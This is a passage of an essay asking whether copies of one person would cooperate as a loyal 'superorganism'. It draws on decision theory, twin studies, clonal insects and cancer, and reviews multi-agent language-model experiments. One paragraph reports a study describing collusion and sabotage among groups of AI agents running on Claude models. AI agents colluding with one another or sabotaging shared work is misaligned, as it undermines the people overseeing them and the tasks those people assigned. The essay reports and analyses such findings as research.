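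Limits on copying are also hard to enforce by contract. A clan could recover the cost of training a member by taking part of her wages, without relying on any special loyalty. But suppose the contract sets a minimum wage and no employer will pay it. A selfish copy who will be deleted unless she finds work has good reason to accept less, and the clan has nothing left to threaten her with. A buyer who obtained just one such copy could make a million more. The clan would therefore need computer security to stop her from leaving at all. That security would be expensive, though a superorganism would also need much of it to keep outsiders from stealing its saved states.

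Hanson's claim that contracts would capture most of the gain therefore looks right for jobs whose results an employer can soon check, including much of the work that suits short-lived copies. It looks weaker for confidential advice, security and control over copying itself. Those are smaller parts of an economy, but Shulman's fears about governments and armies concern this sort of work. Shulman's argument also assumes that copies share goals, which copying alone does not guarantee.

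### Experiments with copied language models

Bostrom applies the argument to any software agents with a common goal, and such agents now exist in large numbers. A language model can act as an agent by using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and an operator can run many copies at once on the same assignment. The copies work without wages, so their failures give some idea of which coordination problems remain when pay is not one of them.

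*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. Teams and single agents had the same computing budget, and in the main experiments all agents in a team used the same model. On average, the teams did 0.3 per cent worse than a single agent, but results varied widely by task. On financial analysis, teams with a central coordinator did 81 per cent better, because separate agents could read company filings, news and operating data at the same time. On a planning task from the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse.

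In the Minecraft records, a single agent made a diorite wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, though the lookup was instant and every agent could see the inventory. Only the third agent did anything necessary. The job did not need dividing, and the teams used up their budget on messages about it.

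Teams also needed 58 to 515 per cent more turns of reasoning than one agent, depending on how they were organised. Doubling a team's size roughly tripled the number of turns. By Kim and colleagues' measure, errors spread about four times as much in teams that pooled their answers without comparing them as in teams where a coordinator reviewed the work.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines 1,642 recorded runs of seven popular systems and sorts the failures into 14 types. Some came from badly specified roles or tasks, others from agents misunderstanding or ignoring one another, and others from poor checking of the result. Agents withheld information from a colleague in only 0.85 per cent of cases. Much more often, they repeated steps, failed to notice that they had finished, or acted inconsistently with their own reasoning.

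Discussion does not reliably correct these mistakes. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied 3,211 failed discussions on subjects from medicine to finance. Many of the failures began only after the agents had seen each other's answers. They agreed too early, dropped a correct minority view, or kept a mistaken framing from one round to the next. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports similar trouble in forecasting, where the type of mistake changed with the method of coordination. When agents criticised each other, a correct minority opinion was lost. When they passed the work down a line, they produced a confident forecast based on evidence nobody had checked. When they sought consensus, the group moved towards the middle.

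Most of these are failures of competence. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes them from cases in which agents harm the group by successfully pursuing their own goals. Shared goals would prevent only the second kind. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) helps identify those failures by comparing agents in one shared workspace with agents that keep private information and act for different people. Some failures occur only when agents are separated in this way, while others, including lost conversation histories and repeated steps, come from sharing a workspace and do not arise when each agent keeps its own records.

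Agents that run on the same model do not necessarily share a goal either. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes collusion, sabotage and coordination failures in groups of agents that all ran on Claude models. The agents worked together efficiently when one could treat another as a tool with defined inputs and outputs, but badly when they were long-lived equals with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

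Larger teams have since done much better on suitable work, although *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of teams building web applications, found that computing cost per agent was lowest at about eight agents, after which coordination began to dominate. On 9 November 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) described a team of 1,000 agents that used general tools and a shared database to reproduce a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the time as 30 hours. The first such proof, reported that September in *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, 2026), took dozens of agents 11 days and included 29,500 intermediate theorems. The second run was about nine times as fast with perhaps twenty times as many agents, but the model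 and software had also changed, so the comparison only roughly indicates what the extra agents contributed.

Formal mathematics is easier to divide among a large team than most legal or managerial work. Each intermediate theorem is a separate job with an exact statement, and a program checks the proof, so no agent has to trust another's work or read all of it.

Emulations would probably coordinate better than the models of 2025 on work that needs long memory or a sense of what a colleague has misunderstood, since people are fairly good at both. The exact percentages should therefore not carry over to emulations. But planning should still suffer when a team splits it up, because each step depends on the last and any division forces one worker to explain what she already knows to another. These experiments also compare a team with a single agent on the same budget, whereas Shulman compares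 a loyal team with a selfish one. They are therefore better evidence about the coordination costs that remain than about how much loyalty saves.

Shulman's method for longer jobs could spare an emulation clan some of the remaining coordination if one lawyer read the case and planned the work before the firm copied her. Each copy would start with the same understanding of the case and the plan, and would need to tell the others only what she had learned since being copied.

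## Why a copy of a selfish person is not an ally

Copies can follow a plan they made before copying only if each still wants to carry it out afterwards. Bostrom (2014) points out in a note to chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* that copying does not guarantee this. If Bob is selfish, his copy is selfish too, but each cares about himself, so they have different goals.

### Preferences about oneself

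Bob's selfishness is an *indexical preference*, meaning a preference about oneself as such. The wish "that I survive" is another. If a firm copies its tax lawyer into B and C, both may wake up thinking "I want the bonus". They would then be rivals, because "I" refers to whoever uses it, so each copy wants the bonus for itself.

Let *u*(*w*, *i*) be the value that person *i* places on *w*, a complete description of how things turn out. Copying a person duplicates the function *u* but changes *i*. A purely selfish lawyer has the function *u*(*w*, *i*) = *x*<sub>*i*</sub>, where *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is what person *i* gets, so B tries to maximise *x*<sub>B</sub> and C tries to maximise *x*<sub>C</sub>. A function that leaves out *i*, such as *u*(*w*) = *x*<sub>B</sub> + *x*<sub>C</sub>, ranks outcomes the same way whoever holds it, so two copies with only this kind of preference have the same goal.

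Most people have both kinds. Suppose the lawyer has a daughter. B and C agree in wanting her to be healthy and happy, because "my daughter" refers to the same child for both of them. But each also wants to be the one who has dinner with her tonight, and only one of them can be.

Katja Grace, a researcher who ran an online reading group on Bostrom's book, has similarly argued that copies of a person would probably agree on whether the world should be more capitalist, but each would still want the money for herself. Grace suspects that many coordination failures, perhaps most, come from selfish differences like this one. If so, copying one person would remove conflicts about how the world should be but leave the more troublesome selfish ones.

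For this reason Bostrom treats creating a superorganism as a partial solution to what he calls the control problem, the problem of how to make an artificial agent pursue the goals its makers intend. A full solution would let the makers give an agent any goal they liked. To create a superorganism, they only need to give many agents the same goal, even if they can't choose that goal freely. They could copy a person who already cares more about some cause than about herself.

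### Two copies in a prisoner's dilemma

Suppose B and C each work on half of a client's file, and the firm pays them separately. Each finds something that would help the other. Each can share it (cooperate) or keep it and take the credit (defect), and must choose before learning what the other has done. The table gives their bonuses in thousands of dollars, with B's first. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

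| | C cooperates | C defects |
|---|---|---|
| B cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| B defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is selfish, she does better by defecting, whatever C does. She gets 5 instead of 3 if C cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if C defects. C is in the same position, so both defect and get 1 each, just as two unrelated selfish people would.

If each copy values the sum of the two bonuses, cooperating is better whatever the other does. When C cooperates, the total is 6 if B also cooperates and 5 if she defects. When C defects, the total is 5 if B cooperates and 2 if she also defects. So both cooperate, and neither needs to predict the other's choice.

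Suppose instead that each copy values a dollar for her sibling at *a* of her own. Cooperating is then always the better choice only if *a* is more than two thirds. At *a* = 0.5, B wants to defect if C cooperates and cooperate if C defects, but two copies inclined to act alike will find it hard to make opposite choices. In equilibrium each would cooperate two thirds of the time, and they would average about 2.6. Partial concern therefore recovers nearly four fifths of what selfish copies lose in this game, although each can still exploit the other.

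### Cooperation from similarity

Selfish copies may still have a reason to cooperate, because each can expect the other to think as she does. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter developed this idea in a 1983 magazine column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter 1985). He compares the choice to an arithmetic problem. Two schoolchildren who divide 507 by 13 correctly will both get 39, though neither influences the other. If the prisoner's dilemma likewise has one correct answer, all ideally rational players will reach it. They can rule out the outcomes in which they choose differently, so they need only compare the payoff of 3 each for mutual cooperation with the payoff of 1 each for mutual defection. Hofstadter uses the word *superrational* for players who reason this way and rely on one another to do so.

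He tried the idea on twenty friends. Each made a single choice, which counted against all nineteen others, with the same payoffs in dollars. Universal cooperation would have earned them $57 each and universal defection $19. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so the defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. Some cooperated for other reasons. One flipped a coin, and another did not want an international magazine to report that he had defected.

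Hofstadter's friends had little in common beyond intelligence and an interest in puzzles. Two copies that started from the same saved state a minute ago have far better grounds for expecting to agree. Suppose B thinks C will make the same choice as she does with probability *p*, whichever choice that is. B can expect 3*p* if she cooperates and 5 − 4*p* if she defects, so cooperating has the higher expected payoff when *p* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Hofstadter's friends chose alike in only 56 per cent of their pairings.

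Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, connected this reasoning to an older puzzle, Newcomb's problem. A player can take a sealed box alone or take it together with a visible thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the sealed box if, and only if, he expected the player to leave the thousand. Lewis observed that a good way to predict someone's choice is to watch what a replica of her does. A fellow prisoner is a rough replica, so each prisoner faces a version of Newcomb's problem. With these sums, a prisoner who treats her own choice as evidence should cooperate if she thinks the other's choice is more than 50.05 per cent likely to match hers.

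Under *causal decision theory*, this calculation is wrong because B should consider only what her action would bring about, and her choice cannot change C's. If C has cooperated, B gains $2,000 by defecting, and if C has defected, she gains $1,000. Lewis held this view and thought it rational to betray a partner however alike the two were, and however certain they were of deciding alike. Under *evidential decision theory*, B should choose the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out, so she should cooperate when the match is close enough.

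Leslie (1991) defends cooperation by imagining a universe with two matching halves and an exact double of himself in the other half. If he wants a bird killed over there, he only has to throw a stone at the matching bird here. He does not cause his double's throw, but he can make sure that it happens, which he thinks works just as well. The argument is persuasive for an exact double in identical surroundings, but weaker for emulations whose inputs have already begun to differ, because B can no longer be certain what C will do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, philosophers remain committed to each side.

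A clan's behaviour would depend more on which side its template takes than on which side is right. If the lawyer agrees with Lewis, all her copies will defect, and each will correctly expect the others to do so. Their similarity would then reliably lead to the worse result. An operator could find out which side the template takes by having two copies play the game, but if they cooperated, one trial would not show why. *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner’s Dilemma* suggests that cooperating with an atom-for-atom replica may seem natural partly because people feel sympathy for someone so like themselves.

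A different test would show whether a copy cares about her sibling or was cooperating only because she expected her sibling to do the same. The operator could let B pay $1,000 so that C receives $3,000, with C making no decision. B will pay if she cares about C. If she is selfish, she will keep the money, because C is not making a choice that could match hers.

Large groups of copies would also have to worry about mistakes. Hofstadter describes a game, invented by his friend Bob Wolf, in which each of twenty people may press a button and take $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who refrained get nothing. The danger is what Hofstadter calls "reverberant doubt", in which a player who wavers slightly realises that the others are probably wavering too, which makes her waver more. If the others' lapses are independent, a selfish player should refrain only if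 she thinks each of them is at least 89 per cent likely to refrain, or 99.8 per cent in a game with a thousand players. Copies who valued the group's total could tolerate more doubt, with a threshold of about 76 per cent in the game with twenty, but they too would sometimes have reason to press. Being identical wouldn't protect them, because if one copy has a doubt, the others probably will too.

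### Why similarity does not support self-sacrifice

In the prisoner's dilemma, both copies have the same choice, and each benefits from the other's cooperation. Selfish copies who reason from similarity might therefore leave each other honest notes, take turns at unpleasant work, or not steal from each other. But a copy facing deletion is in a different position from the copy who will benefit from the deletion.

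Suppose the firm can afford to keep only one of B and C, and picks the loser at random. If the loser accepts deletion, the survivor can run for another ten years. If she resists, the dispute uses up so much of the budget that each gets only four. Before the draw, a selfish copy should prefer that the loser accept deletion, because an even chance of ten years is worth five years on average, which is more than four. But once B has lost the draw, she gets four years if she resists and none if she accepts. Even if she is certain that C would have accepted deletion in her place, she gains nothing from that.

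She would accept deletion only if she kept to the policy that had looked best before the draw. Hofstadter thinks a superrational person would do so. In another of his puzzles, any of twenty people can claim a billion dollars by telegram, but the sponsor pays only if exactly one of them sends one. They cannot communicate, so each does best to roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if she rolls one particular number. This gives each a nearly 2 per cent chance of winning. Someone who rolls a different number will be tempted to send a telegram anyway, but Hofstadter replies that if she does, she had never really decided to abide by the die. *Updateless decision theory* generalises this into the rule that an agent should follow the policy that would have looked best before she learned which position she was in.

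On that theory even a selfish B would accept deletion. That would be hard, because she would have minutes to live and would be acting on a calculation that no longer favoured her. The calculation also fails when nearly every copy is deleted. If the firm had made a thousand copies and kept one, the survivor would have to gain more than 4,000 years for a one-in-a-thousand chance of being her to be worth more than four certain years. Short-lived workers may have no surviving sibling. Hanson's contracts could still cover them, because the operator can end a run without the copy's cooperation.

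### What the template wants for her copies

Shulman describes how selfishness could lead to shared goals one generation later. Suppose A, the template, will become B and C. She cares only about her future selves, and about both equally. He argues that A will then probably do best by her own standards if B and C care equally about each other. She therefore has reason to seek training that would make them do so.

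The bonuses in the prisoner's dilemma show why. A's goal is to maximise *x*<sub>B</sub> + *x*<sub>C</sub>. If B and C are selfish, they defect and produce a total of 2. If they both have A's goal instead, they cooperate and produce 6. The same applies to deletion. A prefers ten years for one copy to four years for each, so she wants the loser of the draw to accept deletion. If the training works, B will want that too. A can give B a reason to sacrifice herself, which similarity alone could not do, as long as A acts before B exists.

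However, A might care equally about her future selves in the sense of wanting each to have a decent life, and prefer four years for each to ten for one and none for the other. B and C would inherit this preference and cooperate well, but they would not readily accept deletion. A might also expect to wake up as one particular copy, such as the one who stays in the original hardware. She would then want the other copy to be devoted to that one, but not the reverse. Shulman's argument leads to a superorganism only if A regards all the copies as her own future and is willing to sacrifice one copy's life for another's gain.

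The argument also applies only to a person's copy-descendants. Shulman distinguishes these from her copy-siblings, who came from the same ancestor but are not her future selves. Suppose the firm has already copied the original lawyer into A and D without any special training, and A later becomes B and C. A has a selfish reason to want B and C to care about each other, but not to want them to care about D or D's copies. If every template trained only her own descendants, the clan would become a set of families whose members were loyal to each other but indifferent to the other families.

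To avoid this, a firm that hoped for a single superorganism should settle its template's loyalties before making the first copy. At that point, the original lawyer would want all her descendants to care about one another equally, and any descendant who did so would want to pass that concern on. The firm could not easily instill this concern later, because A and D would each have selfish reasons to insist on terms.

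### Commitments made before the copies differ

A selfish template who could not change what her copies care about could instead limit what they can do. Before copying, she could authorise the operator to draw lots and delete the loser automatically. Hofstadter suggests a similar device for people who doubt their own willpower, a button that rolls a die and immediately acts on the result. This removes the chance to resist, but the loser is still as unwilling to be deleted as before.

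The copies could also make an agreement just after they start. Suppose B and C wake in identical rooms, and neither yet knows which of them she is. A message asks each to sign a promise to share her discoveries and accept the result of the draw. They have the same memories and have seen the same things, so each can be nearly certain that the other will give the same answer. Each has an even chance of losing. If the promise will hold, both the evidential argument and ordinary self-interest favour signing. Ten minutes later, when B knows that she is B and has lost, she would refuse.

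The difficulty is whether the promise will hold. People can already promise to treat one another generously, but they seldom rely on such promises outside marriage, insurance and a few similar arrangements. Copies would have more reason to trust each other, but they would probably still need some enforcement.

Bostrom suggests that an AI program could make a commitment others can check by rewriting itself and letting outsiders read the result. An emulation is harder to read, so it might instead publicly use some method of changing its own motives, if such methods existed, or submit to an outside agency that would enforce its commitment. The agency could be a police force made up of a superorganism. That would not solve the problem for a clan trying to become a superorganism, since somebody would first have to produce loyal police. Changing the copies' motives would amount to Shulman's proposal.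 A clan whose copies remained selfish could still use commitments to divide work and settle disputes, but it would rely on rules to keep its members cooperating, much like the firms it competed with.

### What each copy remembers

A commitment to share may also weaken with experience. Suppose B gives up an evening to help C finish a brief, and C wins the case. B remembers the lost evening but not the satisfaction of winning, which she can learn of only as she would learn of a friend's success. On reflection, B may still approve of the exchange, since the two of them together gained more than they lost. But people's habits respond to what they themselves find rewarding or unpleasant, and after twenty such evenings B may be less willing to help. This is most likely when one copy keeps giving and the other keeps receiving. If the favours alternate, each copy remembers some gains as well as losses.

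An experiment with software copies shows how learning from individual rewards can have this effect. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, on Kimi K2.6, a Chinese language model. The model played prisoner's dilemmas against another copy of itself. If both cooperated, each earned one point, and if both defected, neither earned anything. If only one defected, it earned two points and the other lost one. In one sample from the start of training, the model reasoned that its copy would make the same choice, and cooperated.

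The researchers collected sixteen answers to each problem and graded each answer by the average points it would earn against the others. They then reinforced the answers that scored above the group's average. Defecting always earns one point more than cooperating against the same opponent, so a cooperative answer could never score above the average. Training therefore pushed the model towards defection, even though the answers would have earned more if all had cooperated than if all had defected.

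The change extended to what the model wrote about decision theory in general. It became 3.4 times as likely to say that causal decision theory is correct. Before training, it agreed in none of 20 attempts that cooperating with a twin was irrational, and afterwards it agreed in 18 of 20. Of its answers to 130 questions about decision theory, 24 switched from evidential to causal and two switched the other way.

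The researchers designed the training to produce the effect with few resources, and they do not know how strong it would be in ordinary training. A human brain also learns differently, and nobody would grade how B spends an evening against fifteen alternatives. The way they assigned credit is still relevant, because the same procedure would have favoured cooperation if they had graded each answer by the pair's combined points. Cooperating would then have scored one point higher whatever the other copy did.

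A clan could apply this to its own members. It could pay B and C from a common account, or make sure B attends the celebration when C wins. One-hour workers would hardly need such measures, because they would not run long enough to form the habit. The risk is greater for the long-running copies from which an operator chooses its next template. If the operator promotes the copy with the best individual record, it may pick one who kept her discoveries to herself, and every worker made from her will start with her habits.

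## What identical twins, clonal animals and body cells show

Nobody can yet observe how copies of one person would treat each other after months apart, but biologists have studied many groups whose members share all their genes. Bostrom and Shulman both compare superorganisms to social insects and multicellular life. Shulman adds altruism between relatives, and argues that all these forms of cooperation evolved because of their benefits and that larger benefits create stronger evolutionary pressure. In the standard biological theory, however, the benefit is only one of three quantities that matter.

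### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the British biologist William Hamilton explained how a gene can spread by making its bearer help a relative. The helper may have fewer offspring as a result, but the relative may carry the same gene and have more. Selection favours the help when

*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the number of offspring the helper loses, *b* is the number the relative gains, and *r* is their relatedness, the probability that they share a given gene by descent. Relatedness is 0.5 for full siblings and 1 for clones, including identical twins.

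If an animal has two fewer offspring because it helps a sibling, selection favours helping only if the sibling has more than four extra offspring as a result. If the two animals are clones, more than two extra offspring is enough. Selection therefore favours any sacrifice between clones that gives the pair more offspring in total.

The rule can even favour accepting death. *Self-sacrifice in 'desperado' contests between relatives* discusses fights that only one contestant can survive, such as those between rival queens in some insect colonies. Suppose two sisters are evenly matched. If they fight, there is some risk that both die. If one gives way, she dies and the other lives. With a relatedness of 0.5, selection favours giving way only if the risk that both die in a fight is above one in three. Full sisters among bees, ants and wasps have a relatedness of 0.75, so for them the threshold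 is one in seven. Between clones, any risk is enough. The two lawyers faced a similar choice when their firm could keep only one of them, and a selfish lawyer who had lost the draw had no reason to give way.

The lawyers can differ from the clones because Hamilton's rule predicts what selection favours over many generations, not what an individual wants. An aphid knows nothing about relatedness and behaves as it does because the same behaviour left its ancestors with more descendants. In people, the link between genes and motives is harder to trace. *Going That Extra Mile* notes that people generally give more support to closer relatives, but that researchers disagree about whether people respond to relatedness itself or to other features of the relationship.

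The evidence from ordinary families is mixed. *Hamilton's rule in economic decision-making* describes an experiment in which people stated the most they would pay for someone else to receive $50. Their answers agreed well with the rule, which puts the limit at $25 for a brother or sister. But Khan, Brewer and Archer (2020), in *Genetic Relatedness, Emotional Closeness and Physical Aggression*, found that people felt no closer to full siblings than to half siblings, and reported more conflict and physical aggression with them. Full siblings probably spend more of their childhood in the same home, which gives them more to fight about. Copies who share an employer and a budget could have the same problem.

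### Identical twins

Identical twins are the only people with a relatedness of 1. Fraternal twins are a good comparison because they also grow up together but are no more related than other siblings. In *Cooperation and competition between twins* (Segal and Hershberger, 1999), 59 identical and 37 fraternal pairs played a prisoner's dilemma. According to Frozen Evolution's *Altruistic behavior lowers the biological fitness of its bearer*, the payoffs were the same as in the lawyers' game, but in pennies. The twins sat in different corners of a room and played 100 rounds.

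Identical twins cooperated more than fraternal twins, whose cooperation stayed low throughout the game. But identical twins' cooperation kept rising as they played, so it must have started well short of complete. If each twin had valued the other's pennies in proportion to their relatedness, identical twins would have cooperated every time.

Identical twins may have cooperated more in this experiment because they were better at predicting each other, so the result does not show that they cared more about each other. Even a selfish player has reason to cooperate in a game of 100 rounds, because her partner can punish her in the next round. Identical twins also don't seem to be more cooperative in general. *Social Development of Twins* (DiLalla, 2006) cites an earlier experiment in which children aged 8 to 12 played with an unfamiliar twin instead of their own, and identical twins cooperated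 no more than fraternal ones.

Helping a twin who cannot return the favour in the same task is a better test of concern. *Prosocial and self-interested intra-twin pair behavior in monozygotic and dizygotic twins* (2018) measured how hard 883 twins aged six and a half worked for themselves and for their twin. Identical twins did not work significantly harder for each other than fraternal twins did.

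*Cooperation and competition as a function of zygosity* (Loh and Elliott, 1998) reports an experiment in which 55 pairs of twins in Singapore, aged seven to nine, pulled on an apparatus to win marbles. When the twins had to take turns being rewarded, fraternal twins competed more, as the researchers had predicted. But when every success rewarded both children, identical twins competed much more, arguing over who would use which end of the apparatus. Loh and Elliott suggest that neither identical twin was clearly dominant. Two copies of a lawyer could have the same trouble deciding who leads a case, even if both want the client to win.

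For *Altruistic Behavior among Twins* (2017), Tornero, Sánchez-Romera and colleagues telephoned 1,443 Spanish twins with an average age of 56. Each twin rated the statement "I would sacrifice my life to save my twin's life" from 0 to 10. Identical twins averaged 7.91 and fraternal twins of the same sex 7.44. The difference was statistically significant but less than half as large as the difference between women and men in the same pairs. Identical twins were no more willing than fraternal twins to fight for their twin. These are only statements, and the high score for fraternal twins suggests that many people will say they would die for a sibling who shares only half their genes.

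Feeling at one with a twin may matter more to such answers than sharing genes. Vázquez, Gómez and colleagues (2017), in *Sharing genes fosters identity fusion and altruism*, asked 190 twins from the same Spanish registry how far they agreed with statements such as "I am one with my twin". Identical twins averaged 7.97 out of 10 and fraternal twins 7.01. But most of that gap came from brother-sister pairs, who averaged 6.19, while same-sex fraternal twins averaged 7.76. In a separate sample of 226 twins, this sense of oneness statistically accounted for identical twins' greater willingness to make sacrifices.

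Parents of young children see even less difference. *Using Twins to Better Understand Sibling Relationships* (Mark, Pike and colleagues, 2016) compared parents' reports from 234 families with twins and 173 with other siblings. On average, parents said that identical twins, fraternal twins and ordinary siblings got on equally well.

In *Tacit coordination in monozygotic twins, dizygotic twins and virtual twins*, 180 pairs of children tried to give matching answers without discussion. Identical twins agreed more often than fraternal twins or "virtual twins", who were unrelated children of the same age raised as siblings. Copies should agree even more often, but this helps only with tasks where the right choice is the same for both.

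### Sterile soldiers

Some clonal insects sacrifice far more for each other than twins do. Most aphids reproduce without mating for part of the year, so a colony can consist entirely of one female's clones. In 1977 the Japanese biologist Shigeyuki Aoki described aphid larvae that attack predators and never grow up to reproduce. Many such soldiers live in and defend galls, hollow plant growths that shelter the colony.

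Biologists have found soldiers in only about one aphid species in a hundred, even though nearly all aphids produce clones. A relatedness of 1 is therefore far from sufficient for soldiers to evolve. Fighting must also leave the clone with more descendants than feeding and reproducing would, and for an aphid on an open leaf it usually does not.

Soldiers' willingness to defend a colony also depends on who is in it. Patrick Abbot and colleagues reported in 2001 that aphids of one American species often move into galls founded by other clones. There, the migrants benefit from the residents' defense but take fewer risks themselves and put more into their own growth and reproduction.

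The wasp *Copidosoma floridanum* lays its eggs inside moth eggs. A single wasp egg divides into up to two or three thousand embryos, which grow inside the caterpillar that hatches. Most become ordinary larvae, but some become soldiers that attack competitors and die without reproducing. If the mother has laid one male and one female egg in the same host, the female soldiers kill many of their brothers but rarely harm their own clones. This behavior is close to what Shulman expects of a superorganism, and it shows that such a group can be dangerous even to close relatives outside it.

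### Policing

Honeybee colonies cooperate with much lower relatedness, partly because workers police each other. Workers cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into males. Because the queen mates with a dozen or more males, most of her workers are half-sisters. After allowing for males' smaller genetic contribution to later generations, a worker is related by 0.5 to her own son, 0.25 to the queen's son and 0.125 to a half-sister's son. Selection therefore favours both laying eggs and eating other workers' eggs.

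Workers lay about 7 per cent of a colony's male eggs, but so many of these are eaten that only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son. In 2006 Tom Wenseleers and Francis Ratnieks compared honeybees with nine species of wasp and found that fewer workers tried to lay eggs where policing was more effective. Differences in policing explained the workers' restraint better than differences in relatedness. So even among insects, much apparent devotion is a response to enforcement.

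Clones still need some policing, though they should need less because they have no closer relatives to favour. In the clonal raider ant, all workers can reproduce, and the colony alternates between laying eggs and raising larvae. Workers attack and often kill nestmates whose ovaries become active at the wrong time. Although the ants have the same genes, one that lays eggs out of turn disrupts the colony's schedule. A copy clan would have similar reasons to enforce its schedules and budgets, even if every copy had the same aims.

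### Cancer

The human body is a far larger clone, with some 30 trillion cells descended from one fertilised egg. It replaces roughly 330 billion of them every day, and many of the old ones destroy themselves in an orderly way. This is the closest natural parallel to routine deletion, although a cell has no wishes that could make it resist.

A body's cells start with the same genes but acquire mutations as they divide. Most mutations do little, but a few make a cell divide faster or keep dividing despite signals to stop. That cell's descendants inherit the change and can acquire more, so selection within the body favours cells that multiply even when this harms the body. The result is cancer, which about one in five people develop.

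The body has several defences against cancer. A protein called p53 can stop a damaged cell from dividing or make it destroy itself, and immune cells kill some of those that escape. About half of human cancers have a mutation in the gene for p53, which disables part of this defence. Larger animals need stronger defences because they have more cells that could become cancerous. Elephants have about 20 copies of the p53 gene, while humans have one, and they do not get more cancer than people despite their size.

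A copy clan would face the same problem of numbers. If each of a million copies had a one-in-a-million chance of turning against the clan in a given year, there would be a 63 per cent chance of at least one doing so. But while a cell inherits the mutations of the cells it descends from, an operator can start every worker from the same saved state, so no worker inherits what went wrong in another. The cancer comparison becomes much closer if a disloyal copy can copy herself, or if the operator unknowingly chooses her as the next template.

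### Where the comparison holds

| | What members share at the start | Why they cooperate | How they come to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical twins | Genes | Affection and habit | Separate lives |
| Clonal insects | Genes | Selection among clones, and some policing | Mutation, and different roles |
| Body cells | Genes | Selection among bodies, and policing | Mutation, and different roles |
| Copies of one person | Memories, skills and opinions, as well as inherited traits | The template's motives, training and any enforcement | Separate experience |

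Twins share genes but have separate memories from birth. Copies would have the same memories and opinions up to the moment of copying. *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, a set of speculative notes about human clones, predicts considerable political disagreement within a clan because genes have only a limited influence on political values. Newly made copies would not have this disagreement, but they would still have the indexical preferences that set selfish copies against each other.

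Shared memories might also create loyalty. *The evolution of extreme cooperation via shared dysphoric experiences* studied groups including military veterans, football fans and twins, and found that going through painful experiences together produces a sense of oneness that can motivate self-sacrifice. *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever* reports that the effect fades. The effect may also work differently for copies, because veterans remember their comrades being there with them. Two copies of the lawyer would know exactly how the other felt about her divorce, but each would remember going through it without the other's help.

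The larger difference is that people have no evolved disposition towards copies, because none of their ancestors ever met one. A copy would have to rely on feelings that evolved for relatives and friends, though another copy might trigger some of these strongly. Tornero and colleagues cite research on twins who grew up apart and later met. Identical twins felt closer and more familiar to each other than fraternal twins did, and twins who thought they looked more alike also tended to feel closer. This is encouraging for a clan, because those twins had no shared childhood to explain the bond. But nobody knows whether the feeling would keep growing with similarity or whether meeting an exact copy would be unsettling.

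The twin studies therefore make it plausible that copies of an ordinary person would be somewhat kinder to each other than siblings are, which would make working together somewhat easier. But the studies give little reason to expect the devotion of a soldier aphid. Insects and cells show that such devotion is possible, but it evolved in them over millions of years, and they cannot reconsider it.

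An operator could work much faster than evolution by selecting people for their behavior instead of waiting for genes to spread. Even if people as devoted as a soldier aphid are extremely rare, the operator needs to find only one to copy.

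## Whether people would accept deletion as a short-lived copy

Shulman describes three reasons people might accept deletion. They may not regard it as death, they may think some cause is worth dying for, or they may judge acts by their results (consequentialism) and so approve of replacing one emulation with another that will do more good. Shulman expects the best candidates to combine such views with high productivity.

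Whatever the tax lawyer's reason for accepting deletion, she has to find it convincing twice. She first approves the arrangement before the firm copies her, when she can still expect to go on living. Later, a copy who remembers approving has to accept that her own run ends at five o'clock. No copies exist, so surveys and experiments can measure only what people who haven't been copied believe, fear or say they would do.

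### Forgetting an evening

The view that deletion is not death owes most to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is *Relation R*, not personal identity. Relation R is psychological connectedness or continuity, or both, with the right kind of cause. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering yesterday's meeting or carrying out an intention formed at breakfast. It is strong if a person has at least half as many of these links from one day to the next as nearly everyone ordinarily has. Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connections, so a woman of eighty who remembers nothing of being six can still be continuous with that child through the days in between.

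Parfit thought any cause, including a copying machine, could be the right kind. Suppose the firm saves the lawyer's state at four o'clock and starts two copies, B and C. Both have Relation R to the lawyer as she was at four, so at four she can regard both as her future.

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagined an emulation who could make a copy for a venture that would probably fail, leaving the copy without money or hardware. He wrote that many people would refuse because they would so dislike the prospect of such a "death". Others would mind it little more than being too drunk to remember a party, because they would lose only their experiences since the last copy.

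If the firm deletes B at five and keeps C, C will still remember everything up to four o'clock, so only the memory of B's hour of tax work is lost. The partygoer may lose four or five hours of memories, and in that case deletion erases less.

But the partygoer wakes up with the same brain, which may keep traces of the evening that she would not recognise as memories, such as a lower opinion of a colleague. Nobody continues from B's last thought at five. C is not B's successor in Parfit's sense, because a chain of memories from B at five to C the next day would have to run back to four o'clock and then forward again. Parfit allows continuity to run either way in time but not to change direction.

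### Parfit's branch line

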